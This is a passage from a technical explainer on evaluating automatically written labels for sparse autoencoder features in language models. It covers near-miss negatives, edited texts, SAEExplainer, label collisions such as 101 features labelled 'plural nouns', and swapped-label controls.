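Correlation passes both tests when the researchers compute it over all inputs, but fails when they compute it on 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones. If padding a label makes it cover an extra one in 1,000 inputs, there is a 97.5% chance that none of the 25 random inputs is among those additions. The padded label then gets exactly the same score as the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that sampling so many highly activating inputs makes correlation behave more like recall. They think this is also why Huang and colleagues found such modest F1 scores among labels that OpenAI's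 method had rated highly.

Sampling also made a large difference in a second experiment. The researchers used units with known correct labels, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, to check whether each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, but scored only 0.66 on top and random inputs. Recall scored 0.67.

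Switching to a better measure without changing the sample therefore wouldn't help much. In a sample of 100 texts with "don't stop" or "can't stop" and 100 random negatives, the label "stop" will wrongly fit an average of 0.1 negatives. IoU passes both tests, but the label's IoU is still about 100/100.1, or 0.999.

### The cost of measuring precision

Scoring labels on a large random sample of the whole corpus would address this directly, but it is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 texts per feature costs $588 for 100,000 features when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does the scoring. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the method. If a feature is active on one text in 1,000, a random sample needs 10,000 texts to include about ten activating ones. At the same price per text, detection for 100,000 such features would cost about $59,000.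 Rarer features would need even larger samples.

Gao and colleagues also found that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator took too much computation, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph. This method needs less computation and describes a feature with short patterns of tokens instead of English. It starts with a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to see whether it matters, and turns those that don't into wildcards.

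For the "don't stop" neuron, this method should keep "don't", because the neuron is inactive on "stop" alone. An explainer that only reads activating texts cannot make this check. A computer can also search a large corpus for the resulting patterns without running a language model on each text, which makes precision practical to measure. One of the features that Gao and colleagues show has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another, with no obvious pattern of tokens, has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

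However, token patterns can express very little. They can capture "don't stop", but not "quotation from a court judgment", since a quotation can contain almost any words. Gao and colleagues leave to future work a way of estimating precision for English labels without too much compute. Paulo and colleagues suggest replacing the random negatives with texts that activate similar features, which are much more likely to contain the word or subject that a broad label names.

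## Near misses: resembling texts that do not activate the feature

Near misses are likely to contain the word or subject that a broad label names, so a few of them can expose a label that would pass against a large random sample. If a label wrongly fits one random negative in 1,000, a scorer needs about 3,000 random negatives for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. If the label wrongly fits one near miss in ten, 29 near misses are enough for the same chance.

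Near misses are difficult to obtain. A researcher can search a corpus for texts that resemble the activating ones, use texts that activate a similar feature, or change one thing about an activating text. These methods produce different kinds of near misses, and a label can pass a check against one kind but fail against another.

### Searching for similar sentences

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad and ignore that one feature can respond to several unrelated things. To test labels more strictly, they search by similarity for sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that scoring labels on these sentences exposes biases in existing methods.

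A program can compare the meanings of sentences by turning each one into a list of numbers, as van der Ben and colleagues did with labels. To find near misses, it ranks the corpus by similarity to an activating sentence, runs the language model on the top-ranked sentences, and discards any that activate the feature. For the invented feature that is active on quotations from court judgments, this search would return statutes, contracts and law-journal prose rather than recipes and forum posts. The label "formal writing" fits all of these near misses, so it would do no better than chance at distinguishing them from the quotations.

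The errors a search can uncover depend on how it measures similarity. If a feature responds to "don't stop" but has the label "stop", the text that would expose the error might be about a bus. A search by meaning could miss that text, because the sentences closest to "don't stop singing" may well be about singing, and some won't contain the word "stop". A search for shared words would find it, but for a feature that responds to judgments, it could miss a statute that shares no phrase with them. Using both searches would catch more of the ways a label can be too broad.

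A label's precision depends on how common near misses are in the corpus, as well as on how the label scores against them. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its label fits all of those texts, half of the near misses and nothing else. The label's balanced accuracy against near misses is 0.75, however common they are. If near misses make up one in 500 texts in the corpus, the label wrongly fits one text in 1,000, so its precision is 50%. If they make up one in 20, it wrongly fits 25 texts in 1,000, and its precision is about 4%. The near-miss score can show that a label is too broad, but estimating how often the label would mislead someone on ordinary text also requires the frequency of near misses.

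### Labels with several parts

Ma and colleagues also gave labels a structure with separate components, which helps with features that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature is active on quotations from court judgments and on lists of ingredients. A single phrase that covers both has to be very loose, such as "specialized writing", and will quickly fail a test against near misses. A label with two components can describe each kind of text narrowly. Without such a format, a stricter test would only confirm that every short label for this feature is bad.

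A format with several parts also makes it easier to write a label that passes a near-miss test without describing what the activating texts share. An explainer given ten activating texts could write one component for each. That label would fit all ten texts and exclude nearly every near miss, but it would fail on activating texts the explainer hadn't been given. A label with many parts therefore needs a test of recall on new activating texts as well as a test on near misses.

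The explainer revises its labels in a tree-based search. It writes several revisions of a draft, then revises the more promising ones further, so one bad change doesn't ruin the whole attempt. Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer both improve the labels. They also use their method to study how features' complexity and tendency to have unrelated meanings change from layer to layer.

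SAGE, a system by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), also replaces the single attempt with a series of tests. It writes several candidate labels for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and refines them according to how the feature responds. The most useful test texts are those for which the labels predict different responses. For example, a contract helps to decide between "formal writing" and "quotation from a court judgment" because only the first label predicts activity on it, whereas both predict activity on another judgment.

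### Borrowing texts from a similar feature

Researchers can also find near misses by using the SAE's other features, which Paulo and colleagues suggested as a replacement for random negatives. Features with similar directions often activate on related texts, so a researcher can collect texts that activate a similar feature and keep those that do not activate the feature being tested.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents two similar features from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's system describes the first as instances of the verb "has" and the second as instances of "have", particularly "have" and "had". Neuronpedia labels the first "Phrases indicating possession or ownership". If the narrower descriptions are right, "They have two boats" activates the second feature but not the first. Since the sentence is about ownership, it would then be a near miss for the first feature and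 show that Neuronpedia's label is too broad. Random texts might also reveal this error because "have" is common, but for rarer words, texts that activate a similar feature would provide counterexamples much faster.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also takes its harder set of negatives from similar features. The study mainly examines the effect of removing one dominant direction from the model's internal states before training the SAE. As part of this, it scores labels for the 100 most important features in each of eight models against random inactive texts. It uses AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks an activating text above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

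For Pythia-1.4B, removing the direction raised the average score from 0.551 to 0.732 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two models swapped roles. Scores also rose on GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

A rise in AUC from 0.551 to 0.732 is large, and it suggests that the new labels are much better at separating a feature's texts from unrelated ones. But it doesn't show that the labels are precise, because the negatives are random. AUC also failed Oikarinen and colleagues' Extra Labels Test. Negatives from similar features are a better test of whether a label also excludes the neighbouring subject.

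These negatives depend on what the SAE has learned. If it has no feature for quotations from government ministers, this method is unlikely to supply such a quotation as a near miss for quotations from judges. The available neighbours also change when researchers retrain the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that between 44% and 68% of all features have a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Researchers could therefore test a label against somewhat different near misses in each run, even if its feature recurs.

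### Changing one property of a text

Searching a corpus can only find near misses that the corpus contains. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. To find the label's error, someone has to write a text such as "Goodbye Tom".

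A careful edit changes only one property of an activating text. The table shows three edits to a sentence that activates the invented feature for quotations from judgments.

| Text | Feature | "Formal writing" | "Quotation from a court judgment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court held that "no reasonable jury could have found for the tenant". | Active | Fits | Fits |
| The court held that the tenant's claim had to fail. | Inactive | Fits | Doesn't fit |
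| The minister said that "no reasonable person could have sided with the tenant". | Inactive | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| so the judge goes "no reasonable jury could have found for the tenant" lol | Active | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The label "formal writing" makes the wrong prediction for all three edited texts. It is too broad because the texts remain formal when the quotation or the court is removed, yet they do not activate the feature. It also misses the casual version, which does activate the feature, so the feature does not depend on formality. An edit can expose an overbroad label only if it keeps the property that the label names and changes something else.

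*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a large experiment with the opposite kind of edit. The researchers took 1,000 documents from a general collection and 1,000 peer reviews, half written by people and half by AI. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the description of one active feature at a time and asked it to rewrite the document to remove only that feature. They measured how much each feature's activation changed, as a proportion of its average activation in the training data.

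The edits worked best on peer reviews. In one setting, which used only features whose labels had scored above 0.7, the targeted feature changed by 0.74 on average and the other active features by 0.14. In the least successful setting, on the general collection, the figures were 0.25 and 0.22, so the edits changed the targeted feature barely more than the others. The researchers explain that many common features in the general collection respond to punctuation or sentence boundaries, which a rewrite that preserves the meaning can rarely remove.

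They also compared each edit's effect on the AI detector with the effect of setting the feature to zero. For one detector of AI-written peer reviews, better labels led to more accurate edits. Among labels scoring above 0.7, the correlation between the two effects was 0.78 for the lowest-scoring and 0.87 for the highest-scoring.

This is good evidence that the labels name something the features respond to, but not that the labels are precise. In the earlier example, removing "Tom" from "Hello Tom" would stop the feature from activating, so the label "Tom" would pass. The paper's conclusion says that its experiments show both high precision and high recall, but its limitations section describes labels from such pipelines as high in recall and low in precision. The description in the limitations section fits the evidence better.

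An ambitious label is worth testing both with edits that might activate the feature and with edits that might suppress it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests features that seem to respond to reasoning. It inserts tokens into texts to see whether the tokens alone can activate a feature, and uses a language model to look for counterexamples. The version presented at ICML in 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also describes variants of strongly activating reasoning texts that suppress the feature. A variant that still contains the reasoning is a near miss for the label "reasoning". The paper concludes that, in the settings it examines, SAEs can favour simpler patterns that occur alongside reasoning. For example, a feature active on "therefore" and "let me check" would look like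 a reasoning feature in a collection of worked solutions.

### Choosing between two similar texts

Near misses can also show how useful a label is to a person. In a study by He and colleagues, three annotators saw a label and two texts, and judged which text was more likely to activate the feature. One text activated it strongly, while the other was similar in meaning but had an activation of zero. The annotators judged 50 features and didn't know which method had produced each label. Someone who guessed every time would get 25 right on average.

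The experiment compared labels from five sources. Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The GPT and Claude labels are presumably the ones used in the rest of the paper, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia. SAEExplainer, He and colleagues' own system, is a language model trained to write a label from a feature's direction without reading any activating texts.

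| Source of the labels | Mean correct out of 50 | Share correct | Share of pairs settled by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 62% | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 27% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 75% |

The last column is a rough correction for guessing. If a label settles a share q of the pairs and the annotator guesses on the rest, the expected share correct is

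q + (1 − q)/2

so q is twice the share correct, minus 1. By this estimate, Neuronpedia's default labels settled only about a quarter of the pairs. A label that fits both texts leaves the annotator guessing, and so does one that is too obscure to apply. A wrong label can also steer the annotator to the wrong text, so the estimate is a net figure.

Fifty features are enough to show that SAEExplainer's labels were more useful than Neuronpedia's default ones. The difference is 25 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 16 points even counting the three annotators as one. SAEExplainer's 6-point lead over Claude is well within that margin, so the ranking of the best two methods could easily change with another 50 features.

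The paper doesn't say how He and colleagues chose the similar texts, so it is hard to know how difficult the pairs were. It also doesn't say whether an annotator saw the same pair several times with different labels. If so, a good label could have helped the annotator answer when the pair came up again with a worse one. However, the researchers randomized the order of the features and questions, which would have spread such help across the methods.

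Asking an annotator which of two texts better fits a label can hide the fact that the label is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to quotations from any judgment but is labelled "quotation from a judgment about tenancy". If the activating text quotes the judgment in a murder trial and the non-activating text is a newspaper report of the same trial, the label fits neither. The annotator will still probably choose the quotation, because it is closer to the label. Asking whether the label fits each text separately would reveal that it is too narrow.

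### The label "web development" and a feature for Dart

He et al. also test labels by having a model write texts from them. One of their examples is feature 1943 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's label describes coding syntax and elements "related to web development or programming instructions". A model given this label wrote a sentence about wrapping a button in an HTML template, and the feature's activation on that sentence was 0.

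SAEExplainer's label for the same feature names the programming language Dart, its core library and several related terms. A text written from that label reached an activation of 135.54, higher than the feature's maximum of 80.59 stored on Neuronpedia.

The HTML sentence fits the first label, which shows that the label is too broad, but not how often it would mislead. The Dart text's success is weaker evidence for the second label, because the text contains most of the label's terms and any one of them might have been enough. If the feature is active on Dart code in general, "Dart code" would be a better label than a list of libraries.

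Across all 300 test features in another layer of the same model, 46% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's labels activated the feature to at least half of its stored maximum. The figure was 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 39% for GPT-5's and 40% for Claude's. This threshold is high, so many of the texts that missed it may still have activated the feature weakly.

Another measure in the paper is meant to show whether a label has clear boundaries. A model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the measure is the difference between the two groups' average activations. But the model is instructed to make the negatives "orthogonal and completely unrelated" to the label, so they are even easier to rule out than random texts. They hardly affect the result. In the same layer, SAEExplainer's difference was 9.86 larger than that of Neuronpedia's default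 labels, with 9.71 coming from the texts meant to activate the feature and only 0.15 from the negatives.

Even a poor label can pass when the negatives are unrelated texts. The paper's "input score" counts a label as correct if its five positive texts have a higher average activation than its five unrelated ones. Neuronpedia's default labels passed this test for 63% of the features in that layer. A single positive text that activates the feature can be enough to pass, so a label as broad as "web development" could pass if one of its five texts mentioned Dart.

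### Showing negatives to the explainer

All of these tests use negatives after the label is written. It might be better to prevent broad labels by showing the explainer some non-activating texts. An explainer that reads a lease next to a quotation from a judgment has a reason not to write "formal writing". Parkhamchuk and Payne blamed the absence of negative cases for some of the bad labels they found, but didn't add any to test that explanation.

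The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* includes inactive documents among the ten that its explainer reads. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the labels into regular expressions (exact search patterns) and compared the matches with each feature's activity. About half of those labels were practically perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

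The labels might have been broader without the negatives. But only some of the ten documents are inactive, and nothing in the procedure makes the inactive ones resemble the active ones. An inactive recipe gives an explainer no reason to mention that "Tom" has to follow "Hello". The researchers suggest using harder negatives and artificial texts. Their check may also be too favourable, because a label like "the word 'thorough'" is much easier to express as a regular expression than a label about a document's argument.

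SAEExplainer provides better evidence that feedback can make labels narrower, although its explainer never reads texts that do not activate the feature. First, He and colleagues train the explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then writes six candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes four short texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the strongest activation among its four texts. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over a plausible one that scored at least 15% lower. They carry out this stage twice.

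A candidate label gets a low score when texts that fit it do not activate the feature, so the explainer learns indirectly from counterexamples. One feature's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it strongly activated the feature. After the first round, the label described shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts strongly activated the feature. The final label specified the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, with details of cancellations, and all of the texts did.

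Narrowing a label doesn't always correct it. Another feature's label began as "HTML tags and their attributes". The first round narrowed it to the opening tag of a table footnote, but still no text written from the label activated the feature strongly. The second round changed the label to tags for superscript, and all the texts written from it activated the feature strongly.

He and colleagues checked whether the final labels were also more distinct from one another. Using 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, they took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also in the top 10% for label similarity. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be about 10%. It was 3.7% for SAEExplainer, 6.7% for Claude and 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, so Neuronpedia's labels were more likely than chance to be similar when the features' directions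 were dissimilar. Broad phrases may be responsible. For example, Neuronpedia's labels for two quite different features both contain "Technical terms related to" followed by an area of computing.

However, because a candidate's score depends on its single strongest text, the feedback favors labels that name a few reliable triggers, even if the feature also responds to other things. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, more of the generated texts activated the feature, but the labels described less accurately how amplifying the feature changes the model's output. He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between strong activation and covering a feature's broader meaning.

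### Why the test needs different texts

Texts used to write a label can't also test it independently. Suppose an explainer reads ten quotations from judgments and ten near misses: four leases, three statutes and three law-journal articles. It could simply list the near misses as exceptions and write "formal writing other than leases, statutes and journal articles". That label correctly classifies all twenty texts, but it would wrongly fit a minister's statement or a company report.

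Small sets of texts can also seem to confirm a pattern that doesn't exist. Suppose a feature is meaningless, and an explainer can propose 1,000 unrelated properties, each of which fits half of all texts. The chance that a particular property fits all five activating texts and none of five near misses is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%, yet that property would do no better than guessing on new texts. With ten texts of each kind, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but the explainer also has more opportunity to add exceptions to its label.

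The same problem arises when the explainer never reads the near misses and a program only uses them to choose among drafts. Suppose ten drafts each classify 70% of texts correctly, and their errors are independent. On a set of 20 texts, the best draft will classify about 17 correctly on average, or 85%. The extra 15 points come from choosing the draft that happened to do best on those texts. A method that revises labels many times, such as the tree-based search of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, therefore needs one set of near misses for revision and another for the final score.

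Dividing the texts at random may not separate them enough. If two almost identical clauses from the same lease end up in different sets, an exception written for the first will also cover the second. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by dividing whole Wikipedia articles, with about 500,000 tokens of articles for writing labels and another 500,000 tokens of different articles for testing them. Near misses from a similarity search need this precaution even more, because the search collects texts that resemble each other.

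SAEExplainer's training rewards labels from which a model can write activating texts, and its main tests largely measure the same ability. Those tests do rely on features that were not used in training, and He and colleagues wrote a new prompt for generating the test texts. But the choice between two similar texts is more independent evidence, because the training did not measure whether a person could use a label to reject a near miss.

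## One label for 101 features: "plural nouns"

A label can pass a test against near misses and still fit many other features equally well. In the preprint *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann counted how often human experts had given several features the same label, and found 101 features labeled "plural nouns". McCann calls this descriptive collision. The opposite problem occurs when a single neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of text and so needs several descriptions.

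### 722 features and 235 labels

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues traced the features that two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, rely on for particular tasks. They labelled these features by hand, in about three words on average.

McCann counts 722 labelled features but only 235 different labels. Of these labels, 129 occur once, and the other 106 cover 593 features, or 82.1% of the total. The table shows some of the most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3.

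| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but a table caption defines the same figure as the number of sites, so they may span fewer layers.

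The preprint gives a mean of 3.07 features per label, which understates how many features share a typical feature's label. Most features belong to large groups with the same label, even though most labels occur only once. A feature picked at random from the 722 belongs, on average, to a group of more than 20.

The feature counts don't add up. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. The preprint doesn't account for the other 24, though anyone could check them against the annotations released with it. If 746 is the right total, between 79% and 86% of the features share a label with another feature, depending on the missing labels. The error is worth fixing, but it hardly affects the argument.

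### Measuring labels in bits

McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. The unit is the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂N bits, so for 722 features it takes 9.50. If a label belongs to n features, someone who has read it still needs log₂n bits to find the right one. Averaging this remainder over all the features gives

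information in the labels = log₂N − Σ (n/N) log₂n

where the sum runs over the different labels. The 129 features with a label of their own add nothing to the sum. "Plural nouns" adds

(101/722) × log₂101 = 0.14 × 6.66 = 0.93 bits

The whole sum is 2.85 bits, and this one label accounts for about a third of it. The labels supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. On average, a reader who knows a feature's label is as uncertain as someone choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2), but a reader given the label "plural nouns" has to choose among 101.

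These figures depend on how many features have labels. Marks and colleagues used Gemma SAEs with 16,384 features each. There are three SAEs for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 1.3 million features in all. Identifying one of those features takes 20.3 bits. The 235 labels could provide at most log₂235, or 7.88 bits, and only if the features were divided evenly among them.

The measure also doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Numbering the features from 1 to 722 would supply all 9.50 bits without describing any of them. Even "text that conveys information" would score 9.50 bits if only one feature had it. "Plural nouns", which 101 features share, is a precise label that excludes verbs and singular nouns, and two people would seldom disagree about whether a word fits it. So a low figure in bits is not evidence that the labels are vague.

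### Features selected for grammatical number

The 82.1% is a poor estimate of how often SAE features in general share a label, because of how Marks and colleagues chose the features. Most of the circuits they labelled by hand concern subject-verb agreement. For these, they gave the model pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then estimated how much this preference would change if each feature's activation in one input were replaced with its activation in the other, and kept the features with the largest effects.

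If a feature activates equally on both inputs, its estimated effect is zero, so the procedure selects features that distinguish singular from plural. Unsurprisingly, 13 of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number. The other two, "she" and "he", probably come from a separate experiment on gender. McCann acknowledges that the exact figures are specific to this collection. He attributes the heavier sharing of labels in Gemma partly to its features being concentrated in one area. Gemma's labels supply 61.8% of the maximum information, and Pythia's supply 80.9%.

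Marks and colleagues also had little reason to give every feature its own label. They wanted to show how a model produces the verb form that matches a noun, and their summary diagrams group features by role, such as detecting a noun's number or promoting a verb form. A label shared by each group suits that purpose.

In the experiment on gender, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia version got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. The researchers inspected 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random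 features made almost no difference.

A shared label does no harm when the features can be treated as a group. If ten features all respond to "she", a researcher who wants to remove gender can remove all ten without telling them apart. But a shared label is a problem for a claim about one particular feature, because the label doesn't distinguish that feature from the others.

### Why features end up with the same label

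Features in different layers may deserve the same label. An SAE is specific to one site, so McCann is right that two features in different layers are distinct objects. But a model can carry the same information through many layers. Marks and colleagues found features in Gemma's circuit for one kind of agreement, from layer 0 to layer 22, that detect a noun's number. "Plural nouns" could correctly describe each, and adding the layer would show which one a researcher meant. McCann accepts that some features may share a label because of this redundancy in the model, not because the labels are defective.

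Repetition across layers doesn't account for all the repeated labels. Of the 106 recurring labels, 46 occur in only one layer, and all ten features labeled "she" are at a single site.

Some features that share a label probably respond to different parts of what the label covers. The annotators' optional notes on "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen. As researchers give an SAE more features, a feature for mathematics may split into separate ones for algebra and geometry. If an annotator then labels both "mathematics", the label is overbroad for each.

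Only 70 features have notes, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Even if every note made its label unique, more than 60% of the features would still share a label. The annotators may not have recorded the differences between these features, or there may have been none. McCann describes the annotators as having full activation data and unlimited time. But for the classifier's features, Marks and colleagues report using an interface that shows the texts with the strongest activations and the feature's effect on the model's output. Differences that appear only at weaker activations would have been easy to miss.

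Two features can also be active on the same words but affect the output differently. According to their notes, some "plural nouns" features predict "are" or "were". If one promotes "are" and another promotes "were", describing their effects on the output will distinguish them, but better descriptions of the activating texts won't.

The label counts can't show how common each of these cases is. That would require comparing the activations of features with the same label, which McCann didn't do.

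### What detection can and cannot miss

McCann argues that detection scores cannot reveal label sharing, and the preprint includes a short proof. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, their detection scores must be equal, because the score depends on nothing else.

The proof is correct but of little interest, because it requires the two features to be active on exactly the same texts. No description of those texts could tell the features apart, so their equal scores aren't a flaw in detection. McCann calls the condition strong and relies on an approximate version, in which features with the same label are active on similar texts and get similar scores.

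That version works better for some labels than for others. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns only in algebra. Most random texts contain a plural noun, so a scorer with the label "plural nouns" would wrongly accept them, and the score would be near chance. A high score would mean the feature is active on most texts with plural nouns. If two features are each active on 95% of those texts, both are active on at least 90% of them, so their activity is much the same and the shared label describes both well.

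Rarer subjects support McCann's argument better. One feature might be active on quotations from criminal judgments and another on quotations from civil ones. With the label "quotation from a court judgment", both would score almost perfectly against random negatives, which rarely contain such quotations. The scores would not show that the label fits both features equally well.

### The discrimination score

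To detect sharing directly, McCann proposes a discrimination score. It asks whether a label can tell a feature's activating texts from those of its most similar neighbours:

1. Run the model over a reference corpus and record which texts activate each feature.
2. For the feature under test, find the k features with the most similar activity. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
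3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
4. Give a scorer the label and ask for the probability that the feature is active on each text.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher probability, and average this share over the neighbours.

Near-miss tests need only texts that leave the feature inactive, whereas every negative here must also activate a particular neighbour.

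In this invented example, feature A is active on plural nouns in science and mathematics, and feature B on plural nouns in science and software documentation. Of 100 texts that activate at least one of them, 60 are scientific and activate both, so the features' similarity is 0.6. The test discards those 60 and draws pairs from the other 40. The last two columns give the scorer's probabilities for the text from A and the text from B.

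| Text that activates only A | Text that activates only B | "Plural nouns" | "Plural nouns in science and mathematics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polynomials share two roots. | The scripts delete old files. | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.15 |
| Parallel lines have equal slopes. | These flags disable the warnings. | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.10 |
| Both matrices have real eigenvalues. | Users can edit their settings. | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.05 |
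| The equations have no common solutions. | The servers store three backups. | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.12 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **2 of 4 (0.5)** | **4 of 4 (1.0)** |

"Plural nouns" fits all eight texts, so small, irrelevant differences determine which text in a pair gets the higher probability. The label is true of feature A but scores 0.5, while the longer label ranks every pair correctly.

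The formula should count a tie as half a correct answer, as AUC normally does. It currently counts a pair only if the feature's own text gets a strictly higher probability. If the scorer gave 0.9 to all eight texts, "plural nouns" would score 0, not the 0.5 that McCann expects.

A high discrimination score isn't enough to show that a label is good. The label "mathematics" would also score 1.0 in the example, although it fits mathematical texts without plural nouns and misses the scientific texts that activate feature A. A label can score high by naming what differs between two features, even if it leaves out what they share. McCann therefore presents the test as an addition to detection and the other existing scores.

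A label can also score low because the features being compared are too similar. If two features are active on almost the same texts, the few texts that activate only one may be borderline cases that no label could rank. Choosing the most similar neighbours makes this more likely, especially if they can come from other layers. Reporting the neighbours' similarity alongside the score would help.

McCann's suggested settings of eight neighbours and four pairs each give 32 pairs per feature. The 95% margin of error on a score near 0.5 is then about 17 percentage points, so the test can tell 0.5 from 0.9 but not from 0.6. McCann estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, but this seems to treat detection as a single judgment. Paulo and colleagues' detection test uses 200 texts per feature, while 32 pairs contain 64.

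McCann describes the test in the preprint but has not run it, so the discrimination score of about 0.5 for "plural nouns" against a similar feature is a prediction.

### Dividing the score by 101

McCann also suggests correcting a label's detection score by dividing it by the number of features that have the label, which needs no new judgments. If "plural nouns" scored 0.95 for some feature, the corrected score would be 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

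This penalizes accurate labels too heavily. A useless label that scores 0.5 by chance would keep its 0.5 if no other feature had it, and would score more than 50 times higher than "plural nouns". An annotator could also restore the 0.95 by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural", which adds no information. The penalty also depends on how many other features have labels, so labelling more Pythia features could lower a Gemma feature's score. Reporting the detection score alongside the number of features that share the label would give readers the same information without these distortions.

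### Machine-written labels

McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat across features at least as often as human-written ones, because automated explainers work from fewer activations and use a narrower range of descriptions. The preprint doesn't test this, and nobody else seems to have published a count of repeated machine-written labels. EleutherAI reports that explanations written by language models resemble human ones, but that comparison doesn't measure how many features share a label.

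The closest evidence is the earlier finding by He and colleagues that features with dissimilar directions were more likely than chance to have similar default labels on Neuronpedia. This supports McCann's expectation, but it concerns similar labels rather than identical ones.

Counting identical labels would probably miss much of the overlap between labels, because models tend to write longer labels with more varied wording. Neuronpedia labels two features of the same Gemma 2 2B SAE "references to annotations in text" and "comments or annotations in code", and a programmer's comment could fit both. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) lists "Terms related to underwater animals and marine research" in one layer and "Terms related to oceanic fauna and their habitats" in another. McCann's method would count all four labels as unique.

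The human labels have the same problem on a smaller scale. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" mean nearly the same thing. Merging them would create a group of 41 features, the second largest in the collection. The remaining uncertainty would rise by less than 0.1 bits, so the overall result for this collection would hardly change.

Counting shared labels when they are machine-written would require grouping phrases by meaning. The cut-off would be hard to choose because van der Ben and colleagues found that even unrelated labels can get high similarity scores. The discrimination score avoids this problem because it tests what a scorer can do with a label, whatever its wording. Exchanging labels at random between features is a less direct check on sharing. In McCann's collection, a "plural nouns" feature would receive the same label again about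 one time in seven.

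## Shuffled labels and randomized networks as controls

In a swapped-label control, researchers score a feature with a label that belongs to another feature. The texts, the activations and the scorer stay the same, so apart from noise in the scorer, only the label can change the result. The idea is the same as giving people personality profiles written for strangers. Whatever score remains after the swap is score that the right label did not earn:

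contribution of the label = score with its own label − score with a swapped label

If a label's balanced accuracy is 0.84 and a swapped label gets 0.50 on the same texts, the label contributes 0.34. If the swapped label gets 0.80, the label contributes only 0.04, and the scorer must be getting most of its answers right for some other reason.

When EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing in July 2024, it included a baseline that gave the scorer a random label for each feature, and plotted the results next to those for labels by a person and by several models. Paulo and colleagues kept this baseline and also applied it to a score for a feature's effect on the output. To compute that score, they amplify a feature while the model writes, then measure how much better a scorer can predict the label after reading the text. Labels written for the features scored higher than labels assigned at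 random.

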